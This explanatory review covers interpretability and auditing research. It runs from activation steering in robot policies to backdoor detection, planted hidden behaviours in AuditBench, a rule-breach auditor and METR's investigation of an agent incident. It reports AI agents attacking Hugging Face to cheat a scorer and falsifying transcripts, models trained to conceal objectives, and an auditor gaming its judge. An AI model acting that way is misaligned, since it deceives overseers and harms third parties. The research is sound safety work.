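Grant and colleagues first published their study in March 2026 and later revised it. It covers more than 420,000 episodes in four simulated benchmarks, using five VLAs and ACT, a smaller model without language. They also tested π0.5 on a real robot arm.

In the main experiment, they recorded a policy's activations during task A. They then gave the policy the scene and instruction for task B, but overwrote its activations with the recorded ones at every step. In π0.5, they overwrote the activations in the last two layers of the action expert. At each step, they checked whether the resulting movement was closer to the policy's normal movement in task A or in task B.

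| Model | Parameters | Episodes | Closer to A, near-ties excluded | Closer to A, near-ties included | Success at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 3 billion | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 1 billion | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 0.45 billion | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 billion | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

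For X-VLA and GR00T, the figures that include near-ties use the hand's velocity and fewer episodes, so they are not directly comparable with the others. Still, they show that the effect is much less uniform than the highest percentages suggest. In π0.5, random vectors of the same size gave results close to the 50% expected by chance. The edit had no effect on ACT, so ACT provides no evidence either way.

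Grant and colleagues conclude that the policies contain "coordinate-bound motor programs", which are movements tied to positions in the workspace rather than to objects. The 99.6% for π0.5 is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because overwriting the expert's last layer leaves the current camera image almost no way to influence the movement. Even a policy that tracked objects perfectly would repeat its old movements under this edit. The researchers report that the edit reproduces the recorded movement exactly if they also reuse the original random starting numbers.

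The same problem affects the test on a real UR10e arm, which used π0.5 policies for stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. With activations recorded during the other task, the arm attempted that task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so without the edit, and only once in 48 runs with random vectors. When the researchers moved the recorded object by 10–15 cm, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs with the edit, but the policy reached the object in its new position without it. The fixed position therefore comes from the recording and doesn't show how the policy normally finds objects.

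Behavioural tests, such as those in which π0.5 failed after objects moved, are better evidence that it depends on positions. Changing the object's name in the instruction also had no statistically significant effect on where the hand finished. In one task, π0.5 failed from all 25 starting conditions in one range but succeeded from 23 of 25 in one neighbouring range and 20 of 25 in the other.

### Information that is present but not used

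In all five VLAs, probes could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy, but the instruction often had little influence on behaviour. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 96% of the tasks in the LIBERO group where the objects indicate what to do. π0.5 completed 31.6% of these tasks, compared with 5.8% in the group where one scene allows several goals. SmolVLA, by contrast, failed every LIBERO task the researchers tried with a blank instruction. When π0.5 was instructed not to do a task, it still did the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

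Grant and colleagues similarly argue that π0.5's failures with moved objects must arise after image processing, on the route to action, because over 99% of the information about the scene is still decodable. Other researchers had attributed these failures to changes in how the model processes images. If Grant and colleagues are right, a developer would retrain the action expert first, rather than the part that processes images.

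The probes don't establish this, because the 99% figures are for identifying an instruction or a task, not for locating objects. A probe could identify the instruction "put the soup in the basket" even if the network no longer encoded the basket's position. A separate probe for the physical state explained only 45% of the variation. To locate the fault, researchers could train a probe to predict an object's coordinates and test it after moving the object. If the probe gives the new position but the arm goes to the old one, the fault probably lies in how the network turns position into movement.

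The researchers have stronger evidence about how the policy uses instructions. They replaced each instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then added a single direction, computed from the difference between runs with the real instruction and runs with the filler, to an early layer of π0.5's backbone. The policy completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 12 with filler alone, 6 with a random direction and 139 with the real instruction. Related edits worked in three of the other four models. These results show that the policies can act on the task information in the edits, but the researchers did not test whether the edit could override a real instruction for another task.

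X-VLA failed completely when the researchers removed any one layer, while SmolVLA usually kept working without one layer of its action expert. Switching off a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. A feature may have no effect because the policy doesn't use it or because other features carry the same information.

### Labelling features by events

In May 2026, Jin and colleagues proposed finding important features through the events of a task, such as grasping and releasing an object. Their method has four steps:

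1. Record the policy and find the points where the path of the hand changes. These are the fewest points that reproduce the path closely when joined by straight lines.
2. Group similar moments within each task, using the camera images, the state of the robot and how much of the task has passed.
3. Rank features by how clearly their activation spikes, rises or falls at these moments.
4. Switch off the top features one at a time and run the policy again.

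In OpenVLA, switching off one of the five top-ranked features reduced success from 68.0% to 48.8% on average. Success was 63.5% when the feature switched off was chosen by its average activation, and 68.7% when it was chosen at random. Events therefore helped identify features that OpenVLA depends on.

Ranking features by events was less useful in π0.5. In the backbone, intervening on the top features from any ranking lowered success by less than 3 points. In the action expert, intervening on the top features from every ranking brought success close to zero in most layers, so ranking by events had no advantage over ranking by activation. Features selected for one task also affected success nearly as much in other tasks, which suggests that they support movement in general rather than one particular event.

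A vision-language model gave the groups of OpenVLA events readable labels such as "grasp", but the ranking did not use these labels. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear. In another experiment, they multiplied single features in the action expert by 1.5. Amplifying one feature made the arm lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher and amplifying another made it lift 6.1 cm higher, and the policy completed every trial. The second feature came from the random sample, so a feature that is useful for controlling the robot may not rank near the top.

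Researchers told π0.5, running on a real ALOHA arm, to approach either red or yellow chips. Suppressing features in the expert's last layer left the hand farther from the correct chips, but the researchers could not reliably control which colour it approached. They kept the edits small because stronger ones could cause large, dangerous movements.

### Steering towards success

In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) edited activations to make policies more reliable. They recorded up to ten successful and ten failed runs of each task and trained linear classifiers to distinguish activations from the successful runs from those from the failed ones. They then added a multiple of a classifier's weights to the activations in each layer of the action expert.

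They tested π0.5 on 15 LIBERO tasks with a changed background or rearranged objects. They chose tasks in which it already succeeded about 10% to 85% of the time, and tuned the strength of the edit separately for each. Every result comes from 150 runs per task:

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| No edit | 44.4% |
| Random direction | 44.0% |
| Adjusting the movements with a classifier's gradient | 43.6% |
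| Choosing the best of 16 candidate movements | 58.6% |
| Adding the average difference between successful and failed runs | 62.6% |
| RoboIRS | 66.2% |

Twelve of the 15 tasks improved. The comparison with a random direction shows that the choice of direction matters, but the advantage over the average difference, which resembles the cheese vector from the maze experiments, is small. On a real robot with a changed background, successes rose from 12 to 22 out of 50 attempts at removing memory from a computer's motherboard, and from 6 to 16 out of 50 at unplugging a USB connector. With so few attempts, the true gain on each task could plausibly be anywhere from a few percentage points to more than 35.

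For each edit, Lei and colleagues chose by trial whether to add or subtract the classifier's weights, which point towards activations typical of failure. They added the weights in six of the 15 simulated tasks and both real ones. In one of these tasks, putting alphabet soup in a basket, success rose from 39.3% to 90.0%. It would therefore be a mistake to label such a direction "failure" and assume that subtracting it improves the policy.

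The directions also depend on the type of mistake. In that task, the policy often picked up butter instead of soup. When the researchers used the same direction in another version of the task, where the policy confused soup with salad dressing, the policy succeeded less often than it did without the edit.

### From steering to auditing

Interventions, most of them with random controls, support the claims that certain activations affect a robot's height, choice of task or success. The evidence for labels such as "slow", "bowl" and "grasp" is weaker, because researchers assigned them by matching features with words, tasks or events. Auditors would need to check that a feature keeps the same meaning when objects, places and instructions change independently. Blind audits of language models, in which researchers plant a known behaviour for auditors to find, offer one way to compare interpretability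 tools.

Grant and colleagues suggest that when a policy fails, the action expert is probably at fault if the arm moves confidently to the wrong place, and the backbone is more likely at fault if the arm stalls. They based these rules on what happened when they disrupted each part. An auditor should treat them as hypotheses, because the arm might also go to the wrong place if the backbone misidentified the object.

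None of these four studies shows that a feature predicted a failure before it happened. Grant and colleagues report that probes predict success with up to 97.7% accuracy, but not how early in a run. If some tasks are harder than others, a probe could also score well just by recognising the task. The classifiers in the RoboIRS study had an average AUC of 0.88, but they learned to recognise failure only from the moment the hand left the area covered by successful runs. By then, the run had already started to go wrong, which an observer could have seen from the hand's position.

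A useful test would run the classifier on new tasks, using only the information available at each moment. It would record how many seconds pass between a warning and the first visible mistake, and how often successful runs trigger false alarms. It should also compare the classifier with a simple monitor that uses only the camera images and the arm's position, to show whether the activations give an earlier warning.

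## Audits of models with a planted behaviour to find

The labels in the robot studies are hard to check because nobody knows what the features represent. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a hidden behaviour into a model. They then ask auditors who don't know what the behaviour is to find it, and score their answers. In some of these tests, tools that read activations have helped. In the largest comparison so far, auditors did better with tools that only send the model many varied prompts. It is still uncertain whether either result holds for behaviours that nobody planted.

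### Why researchers plant a behaviour

When a search of an ordinary model finds nothing, the result is hard to interpret, as the Go experiments showed, but when researchers have planted a behaviour, a miss clearly counts against the audit. They can also repeat the audit on many models and calculate how often it succeeds. Suppose auditors identify the behaviour in 8 of 20 models by talking to them, and in 12 of 20 when they also have a particular tool. The tool raised the success rate from 40% to 60%, so researchers have learned something about the tool as well as about those 20 models.

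A complete test of an auditor also needs models without the planted behaviour, to count false alarms. Without them, an auditor who reports flattery in every model would have a perfect success rate.

### Backdoors in game agents

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) trained an Atari Breakout agent that plays normally until a trigger appears on the screen, then misbehaves. They used this agent to test a clean-up method that other researchers had published in 2022.

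The clean-up method records ordinary screens, works out how they vary, and removes any other variation from each new screen before the agent receives it. Suppose a screen consisted of three numbers, and the third was always 0 in ordinary play. The method would set it to 0 in every new screen. This removes a trigger that changes the third number, but not one that combines ordinary values of the first two in an unusual way.

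In Breakout, the method removed an artificial trigger that didn't belong in the game, and the agent's score recovered. It missed a trigger that looked like normal play, even though the game would never produce that screen. The method took several days to run, longer than the agent's training.

Vyas and colleagues then looked for triggers in an agent's activations, using a small grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The results therefore don't show whether the approach would have worked in Breakout. An agent with a backdoor and one without it both succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 trigger-free runs, so their scores were no help in telling them apart.

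The detector records the usual range of each neuron's activation in clean runs. In a new run, it counts the neurons whose activation falls outside that range and raises an alarm if there are too many. The best version caught 92% of runs with the trigger and raised a false alarm in 3% of runs without it.

The researchers identified this version by comparing many settings on runs that contained the trigger, which a real defender wouldn't have. False alarms would also be a problem if triggers were rare. With the trigger in one run in 1,000, there would be about 33 false alarms for every correct one. An alarm only shows that the activations are unusual, so the auditor would still have to find out what the agent does and what triggers it.

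#### Searching for the trigger

An auditor can also look for a trigger before anyone uses the agent. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) does this for backdoors that respond to a sequence of actions by another participant, such as an opponent in a race. The method, which doesn't need the agent's parameters, tries out the other participant's actions in a simulator, concentrates on those that lower the agent's reward, and extends them into longer sequences.

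They ran up to 1,000 episodes from each of 500 random starting points and measured how often the search found a working trigger. The table compares this with random search and with PolicyCleanse, an earlier method that trains a second agent to look for triggers:

| Agent with a backdoor | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged runner | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
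| Human-shaped runner | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network controller, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network controller, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network controller, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The search found no triggers in clean agents. Its advantage was greatest for the backdoors that were hardest to activate, which ordinary testing is also most likely to miss. On the four-legged runner, PolicyCleanse did no better than random search, so success there is weak evidence that a method works.

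The search looks for low rewards, so it could miss a backdoor that does harm without lowering the reward, unless the auditor adds a rule describing the harm. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may also miss rare triggers. They tested it on Pong and Breakout too, mainly with small patches added to the screen. The 2022 clean-up method handled those patches about equally well, so these tests don't show whether the search would catch a trigger that looks like normal play.

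### A hidden objective in a language model

A language model also has a policy, which maps the conversation so far to the next reply or action. A behaviour planted in the model may not lower any score, so auditors have to identify the behaviour and describe it in words.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues organised an audit of this kind. They trained a language model to do whatever it had learned is scored highly by reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the objective without knowing it beforehand. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) mentions that the teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders.

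The audit showed that people can find a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to rank the tools. People also can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Later in 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can repeat an audit without remembering earlier attempts. The researchers still had only a handful of models to test the agents on.

### AuditBench

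Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on a much larger set of models. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many replies, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another responds to impossible programming problems with code that works only for the test cases.

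The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways:

- **Conversations.** They trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Documents.** They trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behaviour.

Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy, so the researchers trained them further to hide it. The weaker method used example replies that reveal nothing, and the stronger one added revealing replies marked as bad. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gives 56 models.

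#### The auditing agent and its tools

The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. It can always chat with the target model, and the researchers added one other tool at a time. The agent writes up to about 25,000 tokens of its own and then submits ten guesses. Another language model decides whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each model in each of 13 set-ups, nearly 12,000 in total.

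Three of the tools change how the agent prompts the target. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the target continues text outside any conversation. Each tool also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a second language model writes many different prompts and the agent receives all the results.

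Other tools use the target's activations. They include sparse autoencoders, the logit lens from the chess experiments, steering vectors, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
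| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the target's activations. Without the scaffolding, they did not help at all, partly because the agent seldom used them well. The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the investigations that offered it.

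#### Success by training method

Average success across all tools ranged from 51.3% for models trained on documents with weaker hiding to 22.2% for models trained on conversations with stronger hiding. In the harder group, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 lowered it.

Tools that read or change activations helped in only one of the four groups, the one with document training and weaker hiding. Success there rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% across five such tools. In the group with conversation training and weaker hiding, success was about 34% with or without them. In the two groups with stronger hiding, these tools reduced success by almost 4 percentage points on average.

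Scaffolded text completion leads mainly because of its results on the document-trained models. It found the behaviour in 86.6% of investigations for those with weaker hiding and 82.6% for those with stronger hiding. The published averages imply a rate of only about 31% for the conversation-trained models. Document training stores descriptions of the behaviour in the model, and making the model continue raw text may bring them out, which would explain the difference. A behaviour that arises by accident usually has no such documents behind it, so the lower figure probably better predicts how often the tool would find one.

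#### When a useful clue doesn't help

One planted behaviour is scepticism towards laws that regulate AI. In a document-trained model with weaker hiding, the agent found it in one of 16 investigations with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. The autoencoder showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. This model was one of 12 that the researchers had used while developing the tools, so it is a favourable case.

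With other models, the agent had a clue but didn't follow it up. For the model that writes code to fit the test cases, the autoencoder showed features related to the input and output of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about code and missed the behaviour. Honesty steering, by contrast, often made the target admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

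A tool's output can therefore look good when researchers examine it separately, yet fail to improve an audit. This may be partly due to the auditor, since a more capable model might use the same output better.

The scoring is also generous, since nine wrong guesses carry no penalty if the tenth is right. Because every target has a planted behaviour, the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the original Llama model has quirks of its own, so an agent that reports one of these may be right about the model but still fail the test.

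### Looking for broken rules

Companies often know which rules their AI agents should follow, so an auditor can look for breaches of those rules without anyone planting a behaviour. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to pose as a customer and look for such breaches in an AI assistant that searches for and books flights.

The assistant has eight tools, such as flight search and booking, and 20 rules, such as quoting prices only in US dollars and asking for confirmation before changing a booking. The auditor sees only the assistant's replies, but a set of programs also checks the tool calls and the database. In one conversation, for example, the auditor requested a flight without naming a departure airport. The assistant asked for the airport, as it should, but at the same time it ran a search with that field missing, a breach the auditor could not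 see from the reply.

During training, the auditor earns points when the assistant breaks a rule, and more severe breaches are worth more. It gets full points for the first breach of each rule, half for the second and none after that. Five breaches of a 1-point rule therefore earn the auditor 1.5 points, while one breach of a 4-point rule earns 4. It also gets smaller rewards for trying new approaches and writing like a real customer.

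The main measure is coverage, the share of the 20 rules that the assistant broke at least once in 50 conversations:

| Auditor | Coverage, original checks | Coverage, corrected checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of scripted conversations | – | 5% |
| Larger model without training | 35% | 35% |
| Larger model with a few examples | – | 45% |
| Best trained auditors | 60% | 55% |
| Scripts written with an expert's list of what breaks each rule | – | 55% |
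| Larger model playing a cooperative customer | – | 60% |

The corrections were necessary because the language model that judged four of the rules was unreliable. Two of the researchers labelled 208 cases and almost always agreed with each other, but the judge matched them in only 39.6%. One trained auditor learned to exploit the judge's errors. The judge reported 133 breaches of the rule about asking for confirmation at one stage of training and 302 at a later stage, but a fixed check confirmed none of them.

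Training clearly helped, since the auditor, with about 4 billion parameters, beat an untrained model with 30 billion. But the cooperative customer found one more rule than the trained auditor just by trying to complete bookings. Auditors should also run that simple test before paying for a specially trained model.

Coverage of 55% doesn't mean the assistant obeyed the other 45% of the rules. Many rules never came into play, because more than 90% of the assistant's tool calls were searches and it hardly ever made or changed a booking. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a limit on the number of passengers. The auditor repeatedly asked to book for eight people, but the assistant never tried to make the booking, so the check could not show whether it would have respected the limit.

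The trained auditor also found breaches of eight of the 20 rules in an assistant built on a different model. On a separate customer-service benchmark, the gain from training was much smaller, from two broken rules found out of ten to three. Each result comes from a single trained auditor, so it's unclear how much the figures would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

### Planted and natural behaviours

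A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to change a small part of its activations in a readable way, while an accidental behaviour may be spread more widely.

The training method used to plant a behaviour also affects how easy the behaviour is to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* compares models that show the same behaviour equally strongly but learned it through different training methods. Tools for reading activations worked much better on some of these models than on others. The method that made a behaviour easiest to find often differed between behaviours and between tools, so researchers can't simply correct for the effect of training method.

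Some researchers are trying to make planted behaviours more realistic. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes several measures of realism and finds that they correlate with how well auditors do. The evidence comes from models trained on medical questions and does not show that realism itself affects auditors' performance. The paper also warns that researchers could improve a model's scores on these measures without making it more realistic.

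#### Testing explanations by changing the prompt

A different approach is to study behaviours that nobody planted. Their true causes are unknown, so there is no answer key, but researchers can test whether an explanation correctly predicts what the model will do when they change the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that does this automatically:

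1. Give a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collect 30 replies to each.
2. Have a second language model pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Let an agent suggest causes and test them by editing the prompt and collecting new replies.
4. Have another language model judge how well the results support the explanation.

In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B had to explain code with a function that returns random whole numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", although the code did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 replies, which is strong evidence that the names caused most of the errors.

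Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a test for interpretability tools. A predictor, usually the language model Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit will change the behaviour. A change of at least 50 percentage points counts as a yes, and a change of at most 15 counts as a no. In some runs, the predictor can also use one of three tools that read the target's activations: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary text.

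None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models, with predictors from three different companies, even after the researchers adjusted the prompts and settings. The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

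This is a serious warning, because all three tools had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours. But the task changed too, so the result doesn't prove that natural behaviours are harder to find. An auditor in AuditBench has to discover an unknown behaviour, while the predictor already knows the behaviour and has to judge its cause. The predictor also has the full conversation, which may leave little for a tool to add. The researchers limited the tools to reading activations, because a predictor that could change activations might come close to running the experiment itself. That rules out causal interventions, which gave the clearest evidence in the maze, Sokoban and chess studies.

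Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same prediction task to models with planted behaviours. If the tools helped there, the origin of the behaviour would probably explain the difference. If they still didn't help, the task would be the more likely explanation.

CHIVE may be useful to auditors even without such tools. Each investigation costs about one to two dollars and produces an explanation and the experiments that support it. The researchers acknowledge that some explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, but anyone with access to the model can rerun the experiments.

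### Investigating a real incident

Investigators of a real incident have no known answer to check their findings against, and they may be unable to run experiments. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They published the results as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

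They had two main sets of records, both from OpenAI:

- more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another;
- about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, including the reasoning they wrote before acting.

METR estimates that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main communication channel. The agents had falsified small parts of more than 7% of the transcripts. The changes the investigators found were obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones.

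There was far too much text for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was involved in the incident. These agents made errors that the investigators noticed only later. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent's summary did not make clear that an action had been malicious and deceptive.

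#### What the records show about motive

The investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could cheat to get passing scores. Stealing the answers seems to have been less important. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

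The agents' written reasoning gives an auditor much more evidence about motive than their actions alone would. The same attack could have served several purposes, but the reasoning in many separate transcripts supports one of them. The agents' messages to one another support the same conclusion, because they show long-running projects to trick the scorer.

Still, the model's written reasoning may leave out or misstate what caused an action. In CHIVE, an explanation like this would be a hypothesis to test. Investigators could, for example, rerun the agents in a sealed simulation, tell some of them how the scorer works, and check whether those agents stop pursuing the attack. METR couldn't do this with the main model because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access.

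The agreement with OpenAI also limited the investigation's scope, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report notes otherwise. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. It expects a full investigation could take weeks or months.

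Planted behaviours could help show how reliable such investigations are. Researchers could give a group of simulated agents a known reason to break the rules, remove or falsify some of the records, and measure how often investigators with the same tools and the same six days identify that reason.
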